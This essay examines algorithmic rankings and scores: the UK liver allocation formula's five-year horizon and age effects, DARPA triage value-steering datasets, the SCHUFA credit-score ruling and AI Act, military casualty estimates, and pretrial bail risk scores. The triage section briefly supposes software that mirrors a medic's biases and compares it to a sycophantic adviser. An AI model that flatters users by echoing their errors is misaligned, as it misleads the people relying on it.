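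Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. The current formula uses 16 facts about the patient, such as age, blood test results and type of disease, and six about the donor, so a patient's score can change from one liver to the next.

Patients whose livers have suddenly failed come first, whatever their score. Predicted survival is a poor guide for people with certain rarer conditions, so they have a separate list ordered by waiting time. A random draw sends 10% of the livers that reach this stage to that list. If two patients' scores are equal to five decimal places, the one with the lower registration number gets the offer. A surgeon can refuse a liver for a patient but can't move the patient up the ranking.

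Survival without a transplant is hard to forecast because most patients eventually get one. The sickest used to get livers first, so they left the waiting-list data just when they were most likely to die. If statisticians ignored this, waiting would look safer than it is. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a 2021 methods paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, describes how they correct for it by giving more weight to similar patients who stayed on the list. The statisticians also had few data beyond two years, and when updating the formula, they agreed to use a simulated survival curve based on other registries and what was already known.

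### Why five years favored older patients

The forecast stops at five years because the developers didn't have enough data for longer periods. This limit can determine who gets a liver, even though it looks technical.

Suppose a 65-year-old would live one year without a transplant and 12 years with one, and a 30-year-old would live three years without a transplant and 35 years with one. For simplicity, we assume these forecasts are certain.

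| Forecast stops after | Years gained by the 65-year-old | Years gained by the 30-year-old | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 3 = 2 | The 65-year-old |
| 10 years | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 3 = 7 | The 65-year-old |
| 14 years | 12 − 1 = 11 | 14 − 3 = 11 | Tie |
| 20 years | 12 − 1 = 11 | 20 − 3 = 17 | The 30-year-old |
| No limit | 12 − 1 = 11 | 35 − 3 = 32 | The 30-year-old |

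Every row uses the same medical facts. With a five-year limit, both patients count as living for the whole period after a transplant, so the comparison depends only on how soon each would die without one. Extending the forecast to ten years doesn't change the ranking, because both would still be alive then. In this example, the ranking reverses only after 14 years.

Data from 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit show the same pattern. For patients aged 60 or over, the formula predicted a median of 263 days of life without a transplant and 1,599 days with one, out of a possible 1,826. For patients aged 25 to 49, the medians were 861 and 1,573 days. The older patients' median score was nearly twice as high (1,317 against 706), although the two groups' liver disease was equally severe by three standard measures. Some older patients could score high enough to be likely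 to get an offer when their disease was too mild to qualify them for the waiting list, while many younger patients had to be severely ill to score that high.

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues report that a patient group warned in 2015, three years before the algorithm's launch, that its five-year limit left out the extra years of life a young person loses by dying. The formula kept the limit. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the formula mostly measures need, because expected survival after a transplant, counted within that limit, is about four and a half years for most groups of patients. The software therefore applied a different principle from the one the transplant service had announced.

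Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis whom the Financial Times interviewed in 2023, learned by accident that the score existed. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service to explain it, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web app, built by a surgeon who had studied the score, that showed her how her age affected the result.

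A longer forecast might help younger adults less than the example suggests. *Impact of Diverse Clinical Characteristics on Survival Benefit of Liver Transplantation* compares patients who received livers with patients who didn't. The average gain from a transplant was 4.9 years for patients aged 18 to 29, 6.4 for those aged 30 to 49, 6.3 for those aged 50 to 69 and 3.7 for those aged 70 or over. These averages stop at a fixed time limit, so they leave out later decades that young patients might gain. But they give little reason to assume that a longer forecast would always put the youngest first.

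Even an unlimited forecast would not settle who should get the liver. In the example, the 65-year-old will die within a year without a transplant, while the 30-year-old can wait three years and may get another liver. Giving the first liver to the older patient could save both, but only if the younger patient stays well enough for surgery. In BBC News' *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*, liver transplant surgeon Nigel Heaton said that his younger patients deteriorate while they wait, which makes a successful transplant less likely, and that some die.

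### An error in the cancer forecasts

The score also had a problem that was more clearly a factual mistake. It predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it. Statisticians had built separate models for patients with and without cancer, so nobody could see the error by looking at either model alone. Narayanan and colleagues cite a finding that cancer patients rarely received livers through the score in the scheme's first three years.

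The transplant service updated the formula in October 2022 to correct this, and in May 2023 it stopped factoring in whether patients without cancer were in the hospital. It kept the five-year limit. Comparing predictions with actual deaths can reveal errors in how a model accounts for cancer, but it can't show that five years is too short. A model could correctly predict every death in the next five years and still leave out 30 years of a young patient's life.

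### The transplant service's defense and the 2025 review

The transplant service defends the scheme mainly by citing its effect on deaths. Allen, Taylor and colleagues report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the first two years and that survival after a transplant did not get worse. Olive McGowan, the service's chief nurse, told the BBC that it must prevent patients from dying while they wait. Preventing those deaths is a good argument for ranking patients by need, but it doesn't explain why the service should calculate benefit.

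Later results are less clear. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, before the scheme 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. The figure has since ranged from 6% to 12%. Offers also switched from local to national when the score was introduced, so some of the early improvement may have come from that switch.

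Before the 2018 change, patients aged 26 to 39 waited on average about 40 days longer for a liver than patients over 60. By 2023 the gap had grown to 156 days. Krishna Menon, then president of the British Transplantation Society, told the BBC that any change to favor one group would disadvantage another. That is true while livers are scarce, but it is also true of the 2018 change.

In April 2025, seven patient organizations called for a review of how the score uses age, more openness about the formula and some account of patients' quality of life (PSC Support, *NLOS Review*, 2025). One patient described constant itching that made sleep almost impossible, and another had secretly planned suicide after two years on the list. A score that counts only days of life gives this suffering no weight. Including it would mean deciding how many days of survival a year of severe itching is worth. Narayanan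 and colleagues warn that formulas that adjust for quality of life can give disabled people lower priority.

According to PSC Support's *NLOS*, a September 2025 response to the official review's draft report, the draft recommended a score centered on need that included quality of life and more clinical factors. It also recommended an appeals process, a calculator that would show people their scores, and an end to using age as an unadjusted variable. At the end of the year, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the reviewers had finished and that the work was moving into implementation.

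Changing the goal from benefit to need would not by itself help younger patients. The existing model predicts that they will survive longer without a transplant, so a ranking by need that used the same predictions would still put many of them behind older people. Narayanan and colleagues would prefer better data, or a direct adjustment to the age distribution of recipients, to removing age from the formula, because they think what a formula predicts usually matters more for fairness than which facts it uses. Removing age could make the predictions less accurate, but the transplant service could explain that change to patients more easily.

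### Values as a setting in DARPA's program

The liver scheme applies one set of values to everyone on the list. DARPA's In the Moment program, which began in 2022, explores whether software can apply a chosen person's values instead. It focuses on battlefield and mass-casualty triage, where experienced medics may disagree about whom to treat first.

*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), by Hu and colleagues, introduces a dataset of 62 triage scenarios. Unlike most medical tests for AI, these scenarios often have no correct answer. They cover six "decision-maker attributes", including risk aversion, fairness and a focus on protocol. The attributes are tendencies that affect hard choices, and the researchers use them to describe a person's values. They relied on earlier studies and interviews with triage experts to choose attributes that matter to human trust and decisions.

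Each scenario has a description, a question and several choices, with labels showing which choice reflects a high or low level of an attribute. In an invented example, a medic can stay in shelter with one wounded soldier or cross open ground to reach another who is bleeding heavily. Staying would be labeled high in risk aversion.

The simplest way to steer a language model is to put the desired values in its instructions. *DecisionFlow* (2025) describes a prompt with three parts: the scenario, the available actions and a target, such as high risk aversion. Another version also asks the model to reason step by step. Researchers can run the same prompt several times and take the most common answer, which makes the result depend less on chance. These methods don't require retraining the model, so a user could change its apparent values by editing a sentence in the prompt.

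*DecisionFlow* also expanded the dataset. For each original scenario, GPT-4o wrote ten new ones, each with at least one choice at each end of the attribute, and the researchers picked the best 200 by hand. The larger dataset allows more testing, but it also makes a language model's idea of what a fair or cautious medic would do part of the test.

An alignment score measures how often a model makes the choice that matches its target. If a model steered toward high risk aversion picks the cautious option in 16 of 20 scenarios, it scores 80%. Testers also have to steer the model toward low risk aversion, because a model that ignored steering and always picked the cautious option would score 100% when the target was high risk aversion. It would score 0% when the target was low.

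Matching a real person's choices is harder than matching a label. Suppose a medic picks the cautious option in seven of ten scenarios. A model that picked it in a random 70% of cases would have the same overall level of caution but would agree with the medic only 58% of the time on average (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that was always cautious would agree 70% of the time. To do better than either, a model has to learn when and why the medic takes risks, and a single number for risk aversion doesn't contain that information.

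DARPA's larger question is whether people will delegate more decisions to a system that shares their values. An alignment score isn't enough to tell, because a medic might see that a system shares their values and still doubt that it can recognize internal bleeding. A fair experiment would show each medic the choices of two unnamed systems with equal medical skill, one steered toward that medic's attributes and one away from them. If medics delegated to the first system much more than half the time, shared values would probably be the reason.

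However, more delegation would not mean better care. A medic who underestimates older patients' chances of survival might gladly delegate triage to software that makes the same mistake, and the software could then repeat it in every unit that used the medic's settings. As with a sycophantic adviser, people may trust a system because it agrees with them.

Some settings should not be available. One attribute Hu and colleagues tested is moral desert, or whether some patients deserve treatment more than others. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may determine the order in which an army treats the wounded, including wounded enemies. Software that let army medics choose to treat enemy soldiers last would therefore give them an illegal option.

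The same design could make the weights in a military system visible. In the ammunition depot example, Commander A would set the weight to 1 and Commander B would set it to 3, and any reviewer could see which weight had produced the recommendation. But the weight would also be easy to change, as the casualty limit in Gaza reportedly was.

### Where the comparison with an attack breaks down

A donated liver will go to someone, so a transplant service only has to rank patients. It compares one person's survival with another's, in the same units. An army has to compare deaths with military advantage, and it can always decide not to attack. Even a perfect method of ranking liver patients would therefore not help an army decide how many deaths destroying an ammunition depot would justify. This weakens Zając's comparison between casualty limits and triage rules, but it doesn't undermine his point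 that people can responsibly make some life-and-death decisions in advance.

Patients also consent to much of what happens to them. They choose to join the waiting list, their doctors must discuss the risks of different donors with them, and they can refuse a liver. This consent can be poorly informed, as Meredith's was when she joined the list without knowing about the score. But the families living above the depot have not consented to anything and can't refuse the strike.

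Triage can serve a goal that everyone shares. If one rule would save 60 of every 100 patients and another would save 50, people who did not know which patient they would be have good reason to prefer the first, even though some of them will die under it. The families above the depot, by contrast, gain nothing from an enemy's military success, which may harm them further. They do benefit from a law that restrains both armies, because it also protects them from other attacks. That gives both sides a reason to accept a proportionality rule, but it does not give the families a reason to accept whatever weight the attacker chooses.

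A patient who doesn't get a liver dies of liver disease, while the people in the apartment block would probably have lived if nobody had bombed it. Many people think killing someone needs a stronger justification than failing to save someone. Some ventilator plans came closer to killing by allowing doctors to take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another who was more likely to survive. But both patients had entered the hospital under the same rule, and either might have benefited from it.

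The liver rules are also public, and the people they affect can challenge them. The transplant service publishes the inputs, the order of priority and the final tiebreaker. Patient groups commented on the plans before the launch, and patients took part in the 2025 review. But it took ten years to get from the first warning about age to the recommendation to change how the score uses it. Enemy civilians have no comparable role when an attacking army sets its casualty limits.

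Armies also have a reason for secrecy that hospitals lack. If an enemy knew that a strike on a depot needed special approval when it was expected to kill more than three civilians, it could keep four there. An army could still let independent lawyers or legislators examine its limits in private, but the civilians whose lives the limits concern would have no say.

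## Credit scores as decisions in European law

The UK's transplant service both sets the rules for allocating livers and applies them, so patients know which organization to challenge. In consumer lending, one company often predicts whether a person will repay and another decides whether to lend, so each can blame the other for a refusal. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a company may have made a decision even if it supplies only a probability.

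### The SCHUFA case

SCHUFA is a German company that gives banks and other businesses scores for how likely people are to pay what they owe. To calculate a score, it assumes that a person will behave much as people with similar characteristics have behaved.

A lender refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to say which facts it used or how much weight each carried, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

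The data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ appealed to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) to interpret Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

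According to the National Law Review, SCHUFA argued that any harm to an applicant came from the lender's independent decision. This argument resembles Jeffrey's advice that scientists should report only probabilities. The Wiesbaden court doubted that lenders' decisions were so independent, because the score normally determined whether they offered a contract and on what terms.

### How a probability becomes a refusal

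Suppose a bank earns 100 euros on a loan if the borrower repays and loses 900 euros if the borrower defaults. If d is the probability of default, then:

Expected profit = (1 − d) × 100 − d × 900 = 100 − 1,000d

The bank breaks even when d is 10%, so a bank that seeks only profit will refuse anyone with a higher risk. Like the threshold for labeling a building "occupied", this cut-off shifts when costs or values change, even if the estimates stay the same.

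| What the bank counts | Break-even default risk | Applicant with an 8% risk | Applicant with a 12% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A profit of 100 or a loss of 900 | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% | Approve | Refuse |
| A profit of 200, because the bank's own funding has become cheaper | 200 ÷ 1,100 = about 18% | Approve | Approve |
| The original profit and loss, plus a social value of 50 for every loan made | 150 ÷ 1,000 = 15% | Approve | Approve |
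| The original profit and loss, plus 600 of harm to the borrower from each default | 100 ÷ 1,600 = about 6% | Refuse | Refuse |

The last two rows both reflect concern for borrowers, but they move the cut-off in opposite directions. A bank that values access to credit will lend to more people, while one that worries about pushing people into debt will lend to fewer.

A cut-off also excludes people who would have repaid. If 100 applicants each have a 12% risk of default, about 88 will repay and 12 will default. If the bank lent to all of them, it would earn 8,800 euros from those who repay and lose 10,800 on those who default. Refusing them all avoids a net loss of 2,000 euros, but it denies credit to about 88 people who would have repaid.

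The example supports SCHUFA in one respect. The agency supplied the 12%, but the bank chose the 10% cut-off, and another bank might have approved the same person. But if the bank applies its cut-off automatically, an error by the agency can decide the case. A mistaken debt record that raises someone's estimated risk from 8% to 12% will turn an approval into a refusal, possibly without anyone at the bank looking at the record.

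### Why the court called the score a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU divided Article 22 into three conditions. There must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, which easily met the second condition. For the third, the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". A score with that much influence significantly affects the applicant, even though another company sends the refusal.

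The court therefore held that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score and a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. A loan officer's signature on the refusal does not change this if the officer relied strongly on the score, because the relevant automated processing takes place at the agency.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made an automated decision. She could have asked the bank, but a bank generally doesn't know how an agency calculated its score. Companies could therefore have avoided Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

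This argument is persuasive because it doesn't assume that either company acted in bad faith. SCHUFA could truthfully say that it didn't refuse the loan, and the bank that it didn't calculate the score.

### What the ruling required

A score that counts as a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, authorized by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that these duties fall on the agency as well as the lender.

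Germany's law on scoring required agencies to use relevant data and a scientifically recognized statistical method, and it prohibited scores that used only a person's address. But it regulated the use of scores and didn't mention their production, so the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that the law could authorize SCHUFA's work. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court, but added that if the German law was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition in Article 22.

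Lenders can still consult credit scores under the ruling. If a lender doesn't draw strongly on the score, the agency has not made a decision under this test.

### How strongly is "strongly"?

Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about banks' behavior. The judges accepted that finding. Reliance in "almost all cases" is enough, but the judges set no minimum and did not say whether 70% would be enough.

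The test also makes an agency's duties depend on what its customers do. Suppose an agency sends the same score to a bank that refuses 97% of people with low scores and to a phone company that refuses 40% of them. The agency may have made a decision in the first case but not in the second, although it did the same work. It may not know how each customer uses the score.

Agreement between scores and decisions is also an imperfect measure of how much lenders rely on scores. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores. If its loan officers would have refused 90 of those 95 anyway after reading their pay slips and debt records, the score changed five outcomes. If they would have refused 50, it changed 45. To tell these cases apart, one has to compare decisions made with and without the score, as researchers have done for risk scores in criminal courts.

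SCHUFA responded to the ruling by saying that most of its customers considered the score important but not usually decisive on its own. This could be true even if the Wiesbaden court was right. A bank might have 1,000 applicants, of whom 100 have low scores. It refuses 98 of those 100, and it refuses 200 of the others because of their income or existing debts. About two-thirds of its refusals then have nothing to do with a low score, but an applicant with a low score still has almost no chance of approval.

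Lenders have a reason to play down their reliance on credit scores, since admitting it makes Article 22 apply. They could respond by giving loan officers real authority to depart from the score, or by adding a person who approves whatever it implies. The word "solely" in Article 22 had caused concern about such token review long before the ruling, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

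Spain's data protection regulator has suggested ways to tell the difference. Hogan Lovells' *Spanish DPA's guidelines for humanizing automated decisions* lists questions about whether reviewers have the knowledge to evaluate the result, face pressure not to question it, and get the information they need in time to intervene. It is easier to answer these questions than to determine how strongly someone relied on a score. But a competent reviewer with plenty of time might still follow every score, so regulators would need to look at the decisions too.

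### The right to an explanation

The CJEU returned to credit scores in February 2025, in a case against the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had relied on the agency's automated assessment when it refused a customer, CK, a contract costing only 10 euros a month. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) reports that CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal hard to understand.

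According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the court held that CK was entitled to an explanation clear enough for her to understand and challenge the decision. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* reports that the agency also had to explain any difference between the profile it showed her and the one it had used.

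Handing over an algorithm is not enough to explain a credit score, because a formula with hundreds of weights might be complete and accurate but useless to the person being scored. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* notes that a company could instead show how different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the company might tell an applicant that without two missed payments, the estimated risk would have been 8% instead of 12%.

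That explanation still leaves out the cut-off. An applicant who learns that the risk would have been 8% can't tell whether this would have been low enough unless the bank reveals that it refuses people above 10%. The agency can explain the estimate, but it may not know the cut-off or the reasons for it. The applicant needs information from both companies to challenge the whole decision.

Agencies can still object, as SCHUFA did against OQ, that their weights are a trade secret. But a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on each side, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

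### Preparatory tasks under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit scores as a high-risk use of AI, except when the purpose is to detect financial fraud. Providers of high-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, documentation and human oversight. The oversight rules specifically mention automation bias.

Article 6 of the Act exempts some listed systems if they pose no significant risk, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. One exemption covers systems that perform only a preparatory task, but it never applies to a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. This rules out a program that predicts whether a loan applicant will repay, even if its output is only information for somebody else's decision, as SCHUFA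 said of its score. A program that sorts loan documents into folders might qualify.

The Act thus avoids much of the difficulty with "draws strongly", because a regulator doesn't have to measure how often banks follow a credit score before classifying the system as high-risk. The disadvantage is that the Act classifies a score that banks barely use the same way as one that determines the outcome of nearly every application.

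The EU has postponed the high-risk rules for uses such as credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027. EU legislators adopted the amending law on July 8, 2026, and it entered into force on July 27, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. In *AI Omnibus* (2026), the civil society group ECNL welcomed the rejection of some proposed changes but said the law still weakened fundamental rights protections.

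### Proposed changes to Article 22

Article 22 has not changed, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of a package of amendments to EU digital law. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that the rewritten article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

The Commission also proposed clarifying when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract, so that a company could rely on this exception even if a person could have made the decision. If "necessary" meant that no human could make the decision, hardly any loan would qualify, because loan officers assessed applicants long before computers did.

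National governments resisted part of the plan. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to Article 22's structure. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), again described a right not to be subject to automated decisions. But it still allowed a company to automate a decision that a human could make, which would make the contract exception easier for lenders to use. It added that the company should choose the less intrusive of equally effective automated methods, and applicants would keep the right to human intervention.

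The governments agreed on a negotiating position on October 21, 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that this position would also make it easier for companies to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for personal data. That could matter for credit scores, because OQ's case began with a request for personal data. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the final wording depends on negotiations after that.

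### A casualty estimate that commanders nearly always follow

Suppose an army's software estimates civilian deaths for 100 proposed strikes. Commanders approve 58 of the 60 strikes with estimates of five or fewer, and refuse 39 of the 40 with higher estimates. The software doesn't assess whether the harm would be excessive, but a cutoff of five estimated deaths matches the commanders' decisions in 97 of the 100 cases.

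Under the CJEU's reasoning, producing those estimates could count as making decisions if the commanders relied on them. Calling the output an "estimate" would not settle the question, because the court looked at what happens to people as a result. The worry about a gap in protection applies too. If a strike killed 30 people instead of the estimated four, the developer could say that a commander ordered it, and the commander could say that he relied on the estimate. If the commander didn't know how the software reached that figure, an investigator would need an explanation from the developer.

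Credit scoring is only an analogy for targeting. The AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and the GDPR does not govern how armies select targets. The proportionality rule has no equivalent of Article 22, and the families above an ammunition depot can't ask for human review before a strike. An explanation after a strike also comes too late for the people it killed, whereas an applicant who successfully challenges a credit decision may still get a loan.

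A credit score also evaluates an individual applicant, whereas a casualty estimate predicts harm to a group, and the software may have no individual data on most of its members. Lavender's scores are more like credit scores because they rated particular people and because officers reportedly approved targets after about twenty seconds.

Relying heavily on an estimate can be reasonable. If software counts the people in buildings better than officers do, a commander should usually accept its count, but it is dangerous to let the count settle whether the strike goes ahead. A bank that makes similar loans to everyone can reasonably apply one cut-off for default risk, because it stands to gain or lose about the same amount each time. Military advantage varies from one target to the next, so a commander who approves every strike below five expected deaths fails to weigh those deaths against the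 advantage, as the law requires.

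## Pretrial risk scores and the effect of adding a recommendation

The SCHUFA ruling depended on how strongly lenders rely on scores, which is hard to measure. Researchers have come closer to measuring this kind of reliance among American judges who decide on bail. In Kentucky, judges first received only a prediction about each defendant and later a recommendation as well, so researchers can estimate the effect of adding the recommendation.

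After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home until trial or must first deposit money with the court. The judge has to consider public safety and whether the defendant will return to court. Defendants who can't pay stay in jail even though no court has convicted them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail because he couldn't pay $7,500.

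### The Public Safety Assessment and its local matrix

Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) statewide, and many counties elsewhere use it. It predicts whether a released defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested for a violent crime. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *How the PSA Works* explains that the assessment uses nine factors. One is age, and the others concern the current charge and the defendant's record. Race and gender are not among them.

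Each factor adds points. For example, a previous misdemeanor conviction adds 1 point to the total for a new arrest, and a previous sentence of incarceration adds 2. The PSA converts the totals into scores from 1 to 6 for missed court dates and new arrests. For violent crime, judges see only a flag, which appears at 4 points out of 7.

The PSA "doesn't make recommendations about whether to release or detain a person", according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Promoting Success*. Recommendations come from a separate matrix, which local officials write. In this simplified, invented example, two counties use the same score for the risk of a new arrest:

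| Score | County X recommends | County Y recommends |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Release without conditions | Release without conditions |
| 3–4 | Release with text reminders of court dates | Release with weekly check-ins |
| 5–6 | Release with weekly check-ins | Release with weekly check-ins and electronic monitoring |

A defendant with a score of 4 gets text messages in County X and has to report every week in County Y. The counties agree on the risk, but County Y may be less willing to tolerate it, or may just have more staff.

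Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (2022) advises that a matrix should never recommend detention or money bail. But the matrix in Dane County, Wisconsin, recommended cash bail for some defendants during the trial described below.

### How Kentucky separated the recommendation from the score

In 2011 Kentucky used an older score based on 12 questions. A new charge while another case was pending, for example, added 7 points out of a maximum of 24. A court officer phoned the judge, described the case and could mention whether the risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge usually decided within a few minutes.

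That June, a new state law recommended that judges not require money bail from low- or moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and did not change how officers calculated the score. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analyzed about 131,000 bail decisions from before and after the change. The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Because the risk levels were already available, this suggests that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk.

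The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this might have caused some of that rise. Albright therefore compared defendants just below the high-risk cut-off with those just above it. After the law took effect, defendants just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail. Before the law, the gap was 6.5 points, partly because those defendants had a "moderate" label and fewer felony convictions. The recommendation could account for the 6.2-point increase in the gap.

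Albright then estimated that judges had already consulted the risk level in about 80% of cases. With the other 20% taken into account, the recommendation raised the share of defendants who avoided money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off avoided it, so this was a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

Judges also became more lenient toward people charged with misdemeanors who had no risk factors. About 66% of these defendants avoided money bail before the law, and the share rose by about 15 percentage points after it. Judges can easily see that such defendants are low-risk without software, so new information is unlikely to explain the change.

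The score did not determine where the legislature should set the cut-off. About 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, but judges had been releasing only 32% of those defendants without money bail. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have been 4 points instead of 14. A defendant with 10 points would get a release recommendation with a cut-off of 14 but not with a cut-off of 4.

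### Cover for the judge

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can find out whether a person kept in jail would have behaved well. After the law changed, a judge whose lenient decision turned out badly could blame the legislature.

Suppose a judge considers being blamed for a released defendant's crime four times as bad as detaining a defendant. For simplicity, suppose that nobody can pay bail. The judge will then require bail if the chance of a crime is above 25% (1 ÷ 4). If a recommendation of release halves the blame, so that it is only twice as bad as detention, the threshold rises to 50% (1 ÷ 2). The judge would now release a defendant with a 30% risk, even though the judge's prediction is the same.

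*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, a study of bail decisions around elections, fits this explanation. It reports that judges seeking reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to their usual behavior shortly afterward. The number of defendants who broke the rules changed little, which suggests that the judges were responding more to public scrutiny than to better information.

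However, Kentucky's recommendation came from a state law, and some judges may have followed it because they thought they should respect the legislature's wishes. Albright's results can't easily separate that motive from fear of blame. An army would face the same uncertainty if officers followed a recommendation that headquarters had approved.

### Different effects on Black and white defendants

A uniform recommendation can also create new inequalities. In an earlier version of the study, Albright (2024) found that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 17.5 points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with the same score received similar treatment.

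Most of the racial difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants changed their decisions less. Comparing defendants who faced the same judges reduced it by about 75%. The score and the recommendation were the same across the state, so testing the software alone would not have revealed the problem.

### The Dane County trial

Kentucky's law changed for everyone at once, but in Dane County, researchers from Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran a randomized trial of the PSA from 2017 to 2019. The court official deciding on bail received the PSA scores and the matrix's recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases and decided without them in the other half.

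*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyzed interim data on 1,891 first arrests. It counted two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, and not requiring it from someone who then missed court or committed a crime.

The first kind is hard to count because nobody knows how a defendant who had to post cash bail would have behaved without it. Random assignment helps because the two groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each group. Without the PSA, the judge releases 750 without cash bail, and 150 of them break the rules. With it, the judge again releases 750, but only 130 break the rules. The number of well-behaved people released rises from 600 to 620, so 20 fewer well-behaved people must have faced cash bail. Researchers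 can calculate this without knowing which 20 people benefited.

The actual trial found no significant improvement of this kind. The judge agreed with the recommendation in about 70% of cases without seeing it and about 76% after seeing it, but made mistakes about as often either way.

Following the recommendation every time would probably have been worse than the judge's decisions. The researchers could only estimate a range, because no group of defendants had bail set by the PSA alone, but even the most favorable estimates implied more unnecessary cash bail than the judge imposed. Llama 3, an early open language model, was also harsher than the judge when given the same facts, though this is weak evidence about current models.

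Whether the judge or the PSA does better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better if unnecessary cash bail was at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrong release. Below that ratio, the data were inconclusive.

The trial tested the score and the matrix together, so the problem may have been the matrix rather than the score. A more lenient matrix could have recommended less cash bail from the same scores. The same official also decided cases with and without the PSA and may have applied lessons from it to the cases without it, which would make its effect look smaller. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to examine how changes in judges' responses could affect such estimates.

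The county ended randomization before the final results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would provide the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody from January 2020. The county's justice council heard the final report four years later.

### Utah and the question of what bail achieves

In a larger trial in four Utah counties, the judges were much harsher than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 9,855 first arrests. The table combines its figures with those from Dane County.

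| | PSA recommended release without cash bail | Judge did so without seeing the PSA | Judge did so after seeing the PSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dane County | About 64% | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Utah | About 65% | 18.3% | 23.6% |

The recommendations were about equally lenient in both places, but the judges differed in how lenient they were. The defendants and local rules differed too, so the table doesn't show which judges were right. In Utah, seeing the PSA moved judges toward release, as the cover explanation predicts. It also predicts that Dane County's relatively harsh recommendations would increase cash bail, but they did not. The officials there were court commissioners, who aren't elected, so they may have worried less about blame.

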